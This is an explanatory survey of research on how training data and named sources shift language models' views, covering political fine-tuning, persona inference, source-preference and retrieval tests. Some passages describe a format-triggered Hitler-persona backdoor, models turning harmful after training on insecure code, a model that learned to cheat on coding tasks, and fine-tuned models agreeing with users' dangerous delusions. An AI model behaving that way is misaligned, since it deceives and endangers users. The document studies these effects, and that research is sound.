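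A model that scores political answers may itself be politically biased, so Graham and colleagues also used 159 questions with one left-wing and one right-wing option, which can be scored without a model. The left-trained model chose the left-wing option 84% of the time, the balanced one 60% and the right-trained one 23%.

The researchers asked each model "What do you think about" each of eight groups or topics. A judge labeled 28% of the right-trained model's answers extreme, compared with 1% of the left-trained model's and none of the original or balanced models'.

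Putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt takes little compute, and it gave a preview of fine-tuning's effect for the left-leaning data. Across ten subjects, the prompt moved the average score by 0.15, compared with 0.20 after fine-tuning. For the right-leaning data, the prompt moved it by only 0.01, compared with 0.21. But fine-tuning used 200 examples, four times each, so some of the difference between prompting and fine-tuning may come from the amount of data.

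The balanced answers also moved the model to the right. The original model leaned slightly left, so the balanced data may have pulled it toward the middle rather than given it a right-wing slant. The same problem complicates a repeat of the experiment on Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open model from Google. The right-leaning data moved its judged score by −0.04 and the balanced data by −0.06, so the judged scores show no added effect from the right-wing slant. But on the forced choices, the right-leaning data had the larger effect.

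The economics answers also draw political conclusions from the facts they select. The left-leaning answer on taxation concludes that the gains from progressive taxes outweigh their costs, and the right-leaning one recommends low rates. A model trained on these answers learns to state such conclusions about economics, and may then state similar ones about crime. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of selecting facts.

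### Accurate health advice in a persuasive voice

A second set of experiments more closely resembles the vaccine article, which presented accurate figures in a misleading way. Graham and colleagues wrote three kinds of answers to 100 questions about food safety: accurate answers in a scientific voice, accurate answers in the voice of a wellness magazine, and false answers. They also wrote 50 pieces of supplement marketing. They say that research supports every claim in the marketing and that every dose is within the range studies have tested, but the marketing emphasizes whatever helps sell the product.

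Each model then answered 40 prompts from imaginary users with dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy. A judge scored how firmly the model objected, from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for complete disagreement.

| Training data | Average pushback |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.74 |
| Accurate food safety, scientific voice | 0.82 |
| Accurate food safety, wellness voice | 0.58 |
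| Supplement marketing | 0.59 |
| Right-leaning business advice | 0.51 |
| False food-safety advice | 0.10 |

Training on accurate advice in a wellness voice made the model more willing to go along with false beliefs. When a user said that a new 5G tower was causing intrusive thoughts, the trained model sympathized, while the original model had firmly corrected the mistake.

Training on false advice did far more damage than training on a change of voice. The score for business advice, which has nothing to do with health, suggests that the test measures something broader than belief in pseudoscience. A model that has learned to serve customers may simply object less.

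The training text also falls slightly short of what the design requires. In the published examples, the scientific answer on bacteria warns that *Listeria* can multiply in a refrigerator, but the wellness version omits this warning. One marketing answer promises a bride that she "WILL see it" if she takes the supplements consistently, which no study could guarantee.

A separate measure, which ran from rigorous to credulous, rose by 0.48 on health questions after training in the wellness voice. It also rose by 0.27 on the control questions about hobbies. Answers about hobbies such as jigsaw puzzles are unlikely to contain pseudoscience, so some of the increase must reflect how the answers sound.

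### The inferred-author explanation

One explanation for these shifts is that the model infers what kind of author would write the training text, then answers other questions as that author would. Just as an assertion is evidence about a source's reliability, the answers are evidence about their author's outlook:

P(author type, given the answers) ∝ P(author type) × P(answer 1, given author type) × … × P(answer n, given author type)

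The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula assumes that the answers are independent once the author type is known. Suppose each answer is only 1.2 times as likely to come from a right-wing economist as from a neutral one, and both are equally likely at the start. One answer raises the probability of the right-wing author from 50% to about 55%. Two hundred such answers would favor that author by almost seven quadrillion to one, even though a moderator who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them.

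Training doesn't perform this calculation, but it may have a similar result. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. Anthropic, where they work, gives the example of a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then expressed a desire for world domination. On this account, training taught the model what sort of person cheats, and the other behavior came with that character.

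The clearest support comes from work by Jan Betley and co-authors on facts that are harmless individually. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the datasets, a set of 90 short answers to personal questions, such as a favorite composer, that all fit Adolf Hitler's biography. The researchers gave these answers a distinctive format and mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples. After training, GPT-4.1 behaved normally unless a prompt used that format, in which case it took on Hitler's persona and gave harmful answers on other subjects too. None of the facts was false or hateful, so the change must have come from their combination.

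Measurements inside models are consistent with a shared political outlook, though they don't show how fine-tuning changes it. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a single direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican from Democratic text. Given one tweet from each party, this direction ranks them correctly about 94% of the time. Strengthening or removing activity along it while the model was writing changed the slant of the output.

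Soligo (2025) reported in a talk that training models on insecure code, bad medical advice or dangerous sports advice produced nearly the same internal direction in each case. Removing that direction restored normal behavior, even in models trained on a different dataset from the one used to identify it. Training may therefore produce a broad change of character more easily than a separate habit for each subject. Nobody has yet made the same measurement on models trained on defensible but slanted text.

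### Other explanations

The left- and right-leaning economics answers respond to the same questions in the same style. If the models had shifted because they saw a topic more or less often, or because they imitated academic prose, both should have moved the same way, but they moved in opposite directions.

Style affects the size of the shift. Graham and colleagues rewrote the economics answers in a typical chatbot style, keeping the content. The right-trained model's shift on crime shrank from −0.32 to −0.11, and its rate of extreme answers fell from 28% to 2%. The left-trained model's shift on crime changed much less, from +0.20 to +0.17. These results fit both simple copying and the inferred-author explanation, since style is also evidence about the author.

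*Experiences Build Characters* (2026) links style to personality in models further trained on text from different fields. For example, mathematical writing often uses "we", and the model trained on it scored high on agreeableness. But the fields differ in subject matter as well as style, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

Some of the shift looks like word association. Graham and colleagues asked the models which way to turn at a fork in the road. The original model chose right 45% of the time, the right-trained model 49% and the left-trained model 36%. Conservative authors have no known preference for right turns, so the models probably associate the political and physical meanings of "right" and "left". They showed no such shift on questions about east and west.

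*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that ideological shifts from liberal and conservative conversations shrank as the questions moved further from the training data. This is easier to explain if the effects of training spread along associations between topics than if the model simply adopts an author's whole outlook, which might shift its answers as strongly on distant subjects as on close ones. However, an author's views on economics are better evidence about their views on welfare than about their taste in music, so a model that infers an author's outlook could also shift less on distant subjects.

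The model that wrote the training answers could have left traces in them. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes experiments in which normal-looking text transferred a positive sentiment, for instance toward Ronald Reagan, from one model to another. Graham and colleagues can't rule out such a transfer, because they generated each set of slanted answers by prompting a model to play an economist with the matching views. But the slant is visible in the text, and a hidden signal isn't needed to explain the effect.

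Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, whatever the data contains. On 85 prompts designed to draw out extreme right-wing views, the original model scored 0.09 for extremity, while the right-trained and balanced models both scored 0.28. Slant therefore doesn't explain the rise on those prompts. It better explains the extreme answers to neutral questions, since the balanced model never gave any.

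The evidence fits best with a mixture of author inference and simpler associations, with the biographical dataset the hardest case for the alternatives.

### Weaker correction for one kind of framing

In the experiments so far, the model learned to write slanted text. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) instead trained models to judge claims, and varied how strongly training corrected their mistakes. Their dataset, FrameRef, contains 191,817 claims people had checked against Wikipedia. A language model rewrote each claim in five framings: authoritative, consensus, emotional, sensationalist and prestige. For example, a rewrite could put "According to a widely recognized authority on historical figures" before the claim "Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas". A second model rejected rewrites that changed a claim's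 meaning, leaving about 1.07 million versions.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to label 15,000 claims as supported or refuted. The training labels were all correct, but mistakes on false claims in one chosen framing counted 30% as much as other mistakes. Training on web text might create a similar imbalance if official-looking falsehoods attracted fewer rebuttals than crude ones.

They then measured the average probability the model gave to "supported" for false claims. The table compares each version with a model that received full correction.

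| Framing with weaker correction | Change for that framing | Change for the original wording and the other framings |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | +0.053 | +0.047 to +0.056 |
| Sensationalist | +0.033 | +0.031 to +0.035 |
| Prestige | +0.024 | +0.023 to +0.028 |
| Consensus | +0.018 | +0.014 to +0.018 |
| Emotional | −0.019 | −0.029 to −0.022 |

The change spilled over almost completely to other wordings, although De Lima and colleagues describe it as targeted, with partial spillover. A model that received less correction for authoritative falsehoods became more likely to accept falsehoods, by about the same amount whatever their wording. Weaker correction for a similar number of randomly chosen false claims had an even larger effect (+0.109). The models were also barely better than chance to begin with, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.54, where guessing gives 0.50.

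The effect isn't the same for every model. In Mistral 7B, weaker correction made false claims less likely to be accepted.

Small changes in credulity added up when a model's decisions affected what it read next. In a 100-step simulation, accepting a claim led to another on a similar subject or in a similar style, as might happen with a recommendation system. Each run's score was the sum of the log probabilities the model gave to the correct labels, so scores closer to zero are better. The model with weaker correction for authoritative claims scored −148, compared with −129 for the fully corrected model. When the next claim was random, they scored −115 and −111 respectively.

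The simulation's rules contribute to this gap. Once a model accepted a false claim, the next claim was always false too, so a credulous model faced harder material. The result suggests a risk in systems that choose further reading based on what a model has already accepted, but it doesn't estimate how large the effect would be in a real system.

### Naming the frame during training

If a model infers what kind of author wrote a slanted text, telling it why the text is slanted might prevent that inference. Developers do this with an inoculation prompt, an instruction added to the training examples that gives another reason for their content. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether this removes the unwanted behavior or only limits it to cases where the model is given similar instructions.

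With the Hitler biography data, the researchers inoculated models by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. All the tests used the distinctive format from training. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of its responses. With inoculation, seven of ten trained models did so in at most 1% of responses when the test prompt had no instruction. When the researchers restored the training instruction, the rate rose to nearly 100%. The instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought the persona back in up to 90% of responses from some models and in none from others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could trigger it.

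A more specific instruction worked better. It asked for the kind of reply a well-known 20th-century person might have given to a personal question, which is close to what was in the data. The persona then disappeared in every training run and returned only with very similar instructions. Two instructions are too few to establish a rule, but a precise description of a text's framing may contain its effects better than a vague one.

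Mixing in ordinary data had a similar weakness. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time. When asked to format its answers as Python code, it gave harmful ones 22% of the time. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code worked much better, but the model still gave harmful answers 0.4% of the time in the coding format, about ten times as often as without it.

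These experiments mostly used harmful examples, so slanted but accurate text may have a different effect. Graham and colleagues did mix their economics answers with an equal number of neutral examples. The left-leaning shift fell by about half, and the right-leaning shift nearly vanished, remaining significant in only two of ten subjects. But they tested the models trained on this mix with general questions, so they could have missed a slant that returns only when a prompt resembles academic economics.

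### Slanted text in a large corpus

Narrow fine-tuning trains a model on a few hundred answers with the same slant, all from a single character, the assistant. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by millions of authors who disagree, so it may learn which outlook goes with which kind of page without adopting any of them. Later fine-tuning can also overwrite some of what it learned in pretraining.

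In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how a small share of the training text affects a model. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, about 1% of which came from synthetic documents showing AI systems behaving either badly or well. They asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action for an AI assistant.

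| Added documents | Bad choices, situations in the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The bad examples had a small effect that didn't spread, but the effect of the good examples was large and spread more widely. After identical further training, the model given good examples still made fewer bad choices than the one with no additions (9% against 34%, with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest). Diluted text can therefore influence a model's character, though not always broadly, as the bad examples show. The documents also described how an AI assistant behaves, so they were directly related to the character that the test measured, whereas a slanted article about vaccines is not.

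Political news is a more natural case. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese text, further pretraining on one of three collections: news scripted by the Chinese government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's. Training on the other two collections also raised this rate, but by less.

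Since the comparison used matched news, topic frequency is unlikely to explain the extra effect of the scripted articles. But Waight and colleagues didn't separate true statements from false ones, so the model may have learned false claims as well as a slant. They also say that further pretraining only imperfectly approximates changing the original training mix, which would be too expensive to repeat many times.

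None of these experiments trained a model from scratch on an otherwise ordinary corpus with accurate but slanted text added. Researchers could find suitable text with the method in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), which uses language models to classify documents as left, neutral or right by their wording, positions and choice of issues. For a fair test, they would train two models on the same facts in opposite framings, then ask each model about those facts and about unrelated subjects.

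Dilution also varies by language and topic. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that state media supplies up to 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. In a large Chinese web collection, Waight and colleagues matched 1.64% of all documents to state-scripted or state-selected news, but the share ranged from 3% to 24% among documents that mention particular political leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a list of state media domains or a source label would not reveal where most of them originated.

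## Prompt experiments: the same claim under different source names

Unlike fine-tuning experiments, prompt experiments change only what a model reads. Researchers write two prompts that make the same claim in the same words but name different sources, then compare the model's answers. Source preference is the change in the answer when only the named source changes. On the web, Reuters and Infowars articles differ in subject, style and accuracy as well as name, so this design is the simplest way to isolate the effect of the name.

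### What persuades a model when no source is named

Earlier work varied the content and left the source out. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected questions on which websites disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph arguing for yes and one arguing for no, without web addresses, and asked for a one-word answer. They paired each paragraph with at least five opposing ones and showed each pair in both orders. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these trials in which the model's answer matches the paragraph's.

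They then had a language model edit the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone left the win rate about the same or lowered it, compared with a control edit that added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding an opening line to say that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

People often treat references and a neutral tone as signs of credibility, so Wan and colleagues conclude that models and people judge evidence differently. Ignoring the references isn't clearly a mistake, since a reader who can't look up a reference learns little from it. Being persuaded by a line that only repeats the question is harder to defend, because any website could add one. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now several generations old.

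### Invented facts from invented sources

A model may prefer a claim from a real newspaper because its training data supported the claim or because it learned something about that particular newspaper. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, ruled out both explanations by inventing the facts and the sources. They described 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities in short tables, then made copies of each table that differed in a single plausible detail, such as a date of birth. This gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables.

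The sources were of four types: government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users. In one prompt, the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights lists Sarah Kim's date of birth as 14 August 1987, and the user @AthleticStub3286 lists it as 15 October 1986. The model has to choose between the two dates, labeled A and B. The researchers read off the probabilities it gives to the two letters and rescale them to add up to 1. They do this with and without the source names:

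source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

A positive value means that the names moved the model toward answer A.

Subtracting the probability without sources matters because many models favor whichever table comes first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the registry's table is first and the model gives its date a probability of 0.70 without sources and 0.85 with them, a source preference of 0.15. With the tables reversed, the same date gets 0.30 without sources and 0.55 with them, a preference of 0.25. The average preference is 20 percentage points in favor of the registry. Schuster and colleagues averaged over all the pairs, in both orders, for 13 open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters.

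Every model preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 models ranked government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. The combined ranking put government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users nearly tied for last. This ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instruction or replaced the letters with numbers.

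The effect was weaker when the instruction no longer mentioned sources and tables without a source omitted the source line. Part of the measured preference therefore arose because the prompt drew attention to sources.

The agencies also had more relevant expertise. The researchers matched each agency to the kind of entity, so a civil registry supplied the facts about people, while the newspapers and users had no special connection to the entity. A registry should be a better source for a date of birth than a newspaper. The ranking may therefore reflect knowledge of who keeps which records as well as a general trust in government.

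All the models also favored newspapers with a higher circulation and users with more followers. To check that the models weren't just responding to large numbers, the researchers relabeled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared. A source's age, gender, academic title and location had only weak effects. Most models slightly preferred women to men, whereas Schuster and colleagues cite studies in which people trusted men more.

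A model's answers about source credibility don't always match how it uses sources. The researchers also asked each model directly which of two sources was more credible, without any tables. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and source contrast, the direct answer showed a significantly stronger preference in the same direction as the model's behavior, but in 38 it significantly contradicted that behavior. The site ratings that Yang and Menczer collected from language models are direct answers of this kind, so they may not show how those models would treat a retrieved page.

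### How large the preference should be

The reliability formula extends to two sources that contradict each other. Suppose both dates are equally likely at the start, the registry has r = 0.8 and the user has r = 0.2, and an unreliable source picks one of the two dates at random. The registry's statement then makes its date 9 times as likely as the other, and the user's statement makes the other date 1.5 times as likely. Together, they give the registry's date odds of 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86. A reader who began at 0.50 should therefore have a source preference of 36 points.

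With r = 0.5 for the registry and 0.4 for the user, the right answer would be only 6 points. Silverbine Heights doesn't exist, so its registry has no track record and nobody can say which figure is correct. The experiment can show that models rank sources, and that their ranking resembles common human assumptions, but not whether their preferences are too strong or too weak.

When neither table has a source and both dates are equally plausible, the evidence doesn't favor either date. Another version of the test added the option "Can't be answered", which is clearly the best choice in that case. Only one model, Qwen2.5 32B, gave it an average probability above one-half (59%). Two of the OLMo-2 models gave it 0.2%. Adding sources changed that probability only slightly in most models, so most models tend to choose a date whether or not they have a reason to prefer it.

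### Repetition against reputation

The next experiments set one government table against two identical tables from social media. Schuster and colleagues presented the social media tables in three ways and measured how much each presentation shifted the source preference compared with having one table on each side. The results table compares the average shift with the recommended shift, calculated from the formula for the example above.

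| Change to the social media side | Formula's recommendation, in points | Average change in the 13 models, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The same user's table appears twice | 0 | 30.0 |
| A second user posts an identical table | 6 if independent, 0 if copied | 33.9 |
| The second user's name is added above the first user's table | 6 if independent, 0 if copied | 6.2 |

In the first two cases, all 13 models switched to the social media answer. In the third, they still preferred the government, although that case names the same two users as the second. The models therefore responded mainly to the second copy of the text and hardly at all to the second source. The close match between 6 and 6.2 is a coincidence of the invented numbers, but no choice of reliabilities would justify a 30-point change when a user's table appears again.

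In the example, it would take six independent users to outweigh the registry, but the models let one user outweigh it when that user's table appeared twice. This is the miscounting of copies described in the section on probability theory. The models also favored two copies of a table marked "No source available" over a single table from a named source, reversing their earlier preference for attributed information.

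Real copies are rarely identical. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested paraphrases using 1,635 yes-or-no questions and paragraphs from real websites, without source labels. For a random sample of 200 questions, models read a growing number of paragraphs that all opposed their initial answer. The paragraphs either came from different documents or were rewordings of one document.

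| Model | Changed answer, different documents | Changed answer, paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

For Llama 3.1 70B, different documents were more persuasive than paraphrases when there were only one or two, but paraphrases became more persuasive as the number grew. This doesn't prove that the models treated the paraphrases as independent sources, because the different documents may include hedged or less relevant paragraphs, while the paraphrases all make the same point. Still, ten versions of one argument contain no more evidence than the original, so they shouldn't be more persuasive than several different documents.

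When the prompt began with one paragraph on each side of the question, the models needed more evidence to change their answers, and the Llama model gave more weight to distinct documents than to paraphrases. Some smaller models still favored the paraphrases. A search system that deliberately fetched a dissenting page might therefore weaken the effect of copies without having to identify them.

### Training a model to ignore repeats

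Schuster and colleagues tried to correct this by instructing the model to assess the credibility of the sources and not to be influenced by simple repetition. The instruction reduced the effect but in most cases did not restore the original ranking.

They then tried distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the answers of another (the teacher). Both began as the same small model, Gemma-3-4B. The method works as follows:

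1. The teacher, which never changes, sees a prompt with one table from each source and gives probabilities for A and B.
2. The student sees the same prompt and is penalized if its probabilities differ from the teacher's.
3. The student also sees a version in which one table appears twice. It is penalized if its probabilities differ from those the teacher gave without the repeat.

The total penalty, or loss, is:

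loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repeat, student without repeat) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repeat, student with repeat)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The first term preserves the model's existing source preferences, and the second trains it to answer as though the extra copy weren't there. After this stage, training continued for 200 more steps with only the first term.

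Training used newspapers and private individuals as sources, and the tests used government agencies and social media users. The test prompts also asked the model to consider credibility. The results are averages over seven training runs, in points of source preference.

| Contrast | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for government without repetition, before and after |
|---|---|---|
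| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.6 | 29.6 → 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 | 3.4 → 9.1 |

The effect of repetition fell by 79.2% in the first contrast and 78.3% in the second. In the first contrast, 72.5% of the original preference remained, but in the second, the preference for government more than doubled. The trained model also had a different prompt, which may explain some of these changes.

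The researchers tested the method on only one small model, with exact copies of short tables. In that setting, as they acknowledge, a program that deleted duplicates would work just as well. Nobody has shown that the training carries over to the harder cases of paraphrased articles and sites that share a wire story. The training also doesn't teach the model to recognize when sources are independent. A second user who had checked Sarah Kim's birth certificate should add weight to the claim, but a model that has learned to ignore repeated tables could ignore that user too. The student model also inherits the teacher's ranking of sources, whether or not that ranking is good.

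### Real outlets and journals

Experiments with invented sources show how models treat a type of source. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) instead studied real source names, whose reputations models could have learned in training. It tested 12 models from six developers, including GPT-4.1-Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. In the main experiments, a model saw two versions of a news story or research paper with the same meaning, each attributed to a different outlet or journal, and had to choose, for example, the story with the higher journalistic standards. Each pair was shown in both orders, and a source's score is the share of its comparisons that it won.

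The larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to agree with one another. The preferences also depended on the subject, which a single domain rating can't capture. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and medicine but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries.

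A score of 96% measures how consistently the models preferred the journal, not how confident they were in it. The texts were equivalent and the models had to choose one, so even a tiny difference in trust could decide every comparison. Schuster and colleagues' formula instead measures how much the source's name changes the answer.

The models were less consistent in recognizing the same source under different names. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the prompt gave its name, but in only 53% when the prompt gave its handle on the social network X, @apfactcheck. Some caution about handles is reasonable because anyone can register one that resembles a famous name. But the models generally treated a handle like the outlet itself when it resembled the outlet's name, so an impostor with such a handle could benefit from the outlet's reputation.

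Khan and colleagues also replaced the names with credentials. Models consistently preferred journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's recent papers. Their preferences on follower counts were inconsistent, and some models preferred sources with fewer followers. Models also treated a source differently depending on whether the prompt gave its age or the year it was established.

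The origin of the preferences is unclear. Models may learn to associate certain outlets with the words "journalistic standards". Khan and colleagues counted how often the phrase appeared with each outlet's name in ten large collections of training text. Fox News appeared with it often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it less often and ranked high. Simple counts don't explain the ranking, though they also don't distinguish praise of an outlet's standards from attacks on them. Later training matters too, since two models built from the same Llama base had markedly different preferences.

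Source names in a prompt strongly affect a model's answers, but in Slocum and colleagues' training experiment, adding famous institutions to synthetic documents did not make a model more likely to absorb a false claim. The two results are compatible. When a model answers a prompt, the name is right next to the claim and the model is often asked about quality or credibility, whereas in training the name is one detail among thousands of documents that all make the same claim.

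### News selection and instructions to ignore the source

For a more realistic test, Khan and colleagues used AllSides, a website that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same events. For each of 3,855 events, a model received one article of each kind and had to choose one. The researchers hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them between articles.

Showing the outlets' names changed the models' choices substantially, and swapping the names changed them again. Most of the larger models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets, even when those outlets' names appeared on right-leaning articles. The swaps indicate that much of this was a preference for certain outlets. Earlier studies had interpreted a similar pattern as a preference for left-leaning content. *Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result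 for the news articles that models cite.

Telling the models not to favor any particular source did little to change their selections and sometimes increased the skew. This is a failure to follow instructions even if the outlets deserved their reputations, because a user may have good reasons to want a selection based on content alone.

Other instructions did work. When Khan and colleagues had models choose among Amazon sellers, telling GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritize price increased its choice of the cheapest seller from 48% to 70%. Giving more weight to something may be easier for a model than disregarding something it has already read.

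Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, found that a prompt can weaken the influence of a source's name. They showed models that process images a screenshot of a news article and changed only the newspaper's name at the top of the page. In one model, the name had 1.79 times as much influence on judgments of credibility as whether the article was well sourced or full of warning signs. Altering the model's internal activity reduced the name's advantage over the content by 41%, and a prompt written to counter the bias reduced it further. The models and the task both differed from those in the AllSides study, so we can't tell from these results why a prompt worked in one study but not the other.

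The ratio of 1.79 also needs careful interpretation, because the question of whether the page was "a credible, trustworthy news source" is partly about the outlet. A reader who trusts the New York Times could answer yes after seeing one poor article there, even without believing it.

### The author's nationality

A name can also tell a model what sort of person is speaking. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements of opinion on 24 topics, such as vaccine mandates and the war in Ukraine. The same models then rated their agreement with every statement from 0 to 1, under ten descriptions of the author. These included no author, "a person", "a person from China" and the names of the models. Their measure follows the same logic as source preference:

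bias = average agreement with the author described − average agreement with no author

When no author was named, the models' average agreement scores for one another's statements were above 0.90. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by 6.2 percentage points overall and 24.4 points on international politics. On that subject, agreement fell by 14.2 points in xAI's Grok 2 and by 2.6 points in OpenAI's o3-mini. The drop of 4.5 points in Mistral's model was not statistically significant.

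DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty a score of 0.85 when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to someone from China. The stated reason was that a Chinese author would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favor of universal public healthcare also fell, from 0.95 to 0, when the statement was attributed to an American. Its stated reason was that the proposal didn't match the American system.

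Germani and Spitale suggest that the models treat people as sharing their government's position and then rate the statement from that position. Their other results mostly fit this explanation. DeepSeek Reasoner also gave lower scores to Chinese authors who defended press freedom or condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, while agreement with statements on the war in Gaza rose slightly when the author was Chinese. The scores of zero come from individual examples chosen to illustrate the effect, so the averages are a better guide to its usual size.

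If the models do reason this way, they are treating surprise as a reason to disagree. For a factual claim, the reliability formula implies the reverse, as with the anti-vaccine site that concedes a rumor is false. The formula applies only loosely here, because these statements are mostly about what governments should do. Even so, a person's nationality is not a record of past accuracy, and the arguments are the same whoever wrote them.

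### Reasonable evidence or over-discounting

Source preference is not an error in itself. A reader who can't check a date of birth should trust a civil registry more than an anonymous account, and a reader choosing a medical paper has good reason to prefer one from a leading journal. Khan and colleagues don't say whether the preferences they found are desirable. Schuster and colleagues reject a single correct ranking for every context, noting that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalized people are sometimes more credible about their own situation than officials are.

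Researchers can tell that some of the results are errors even without knowing which sources are accurate. A second copy of one user's table adds no evidence, and a newspaper founded in 1926 is as old as one described in 2026 as 100 years old, so a model that treats such cases differently is inconsistent.

We can't tell whether a model's preference for some sources is too strong without some measure of how accurate the sources are. Liao and Cao compared one model's trust in eight newspapers with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check and found a correlation of 0.88. They think most of the preference is warranted, with local mistakes such as ranking the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror. The true correlation could be much lower, because they compared only eight outlets (the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00). The model may also have read the ratings, or articles that repeat them, during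 training. Even if it ranked outlets exactly as the raters do, it could still give the wrong weight to a particular claim.

Over-discounting also requires a true, well-supported claim that the model rejects or omits. Schuster and colleagues' facts are invented, so neither date of birth is true. Khan and colleagues' paired stories have the same meaning, so choosing one does not reject anything in the other. The AllSides study comes closest, because a model that skips an accurate article because of its outlet's name may leave its user without facts that the chosen article lacks. However, the researchers recorded which articles the models chose and did not check their claims. A model that had to choose one of three articles would also omit something no matter how well it judged the sources.

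An outlet's name is useful even to a model that can read the full article, as the AllSides models could. The model can judge whether the article's reasoning is sound, but it usually can't tell from the text whether a quotation is genuine or what the reporter left out. Yudkowsky's argument that evidence screens off authority doesn't cover those questions, because it applies only to what a reader can check. The name should matter less when the article links to a public document that the model can open.

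The credulity error is easier to identify on questions with known answers. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked models trivia questions and added a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". The note overturned 45–88% of previously correct answers in seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4, although it didn't name the source or give any evidence for the answer.

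## Retrieval experiments: whether models discount bad documents and question official-looking ones

Retrieval gives a model more information about reliability than the source names in the prompt experiments, because it receives whole documents whose subject, style and web address may all hint at how reliable they are. It also usually has to answer a question from these documents without first being asked to rank the sources. Some researchers have tested whether models ignore documents from obviously poor sources, and others have tested whether models notice false statements in documents that look official.

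### Invented agencies in fan fiction

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) tests models' media literacy with documents about government agencies, crimes and natural disasters that don't exist. Training data can't contain an invented agency's budget, so a model that states one must have taken it from a document. GPT-4o wrote the documents in seven styles: Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous message board 4chan, the story site fanfiction.net, and rambling conspiratorial texts with no known author. In one pair, a Britannica-style entry gives a disability institute's budget as $11 billion, while a character in a fan fiction story remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion.

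The test has three tasks, and in each the prompt tells the model to disregard untrustworthy documents:

- **Ignoring dubious sources.** The model gets a factual question, one poor source that answers it and 15 irrelevant web pages. It should reply that it doesn't know.
- **Resolving contradictions.** A good source and a poor one give slightly different figures, and the model should give the good source's figure.
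- **Active filtering.** The model writes a factual summary from a good source and a poor one that contain different facts. A second model checks whether anything from the poor source got in.

The table shows error rates, averaged over the different sources.

| Task | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring dubious sources | 99.5% | 97.4% | 99.7% | 51.8% |
| Resolving contradictions | 20.3% | 3.5% | 5.4% | 9.3% |
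| Active filtering, Reddit as the poor source | 70.6% | 73.3% | 72.5% | 62.6% |
| Active filtering, other poor sources | 30.9% | 31.2% | 47.9% | 10.0% |

On the first task, even the lowest error rate was 37.3%, for Gemini with 4chan. Gemini's error rate with fan fiction was 71.3%.

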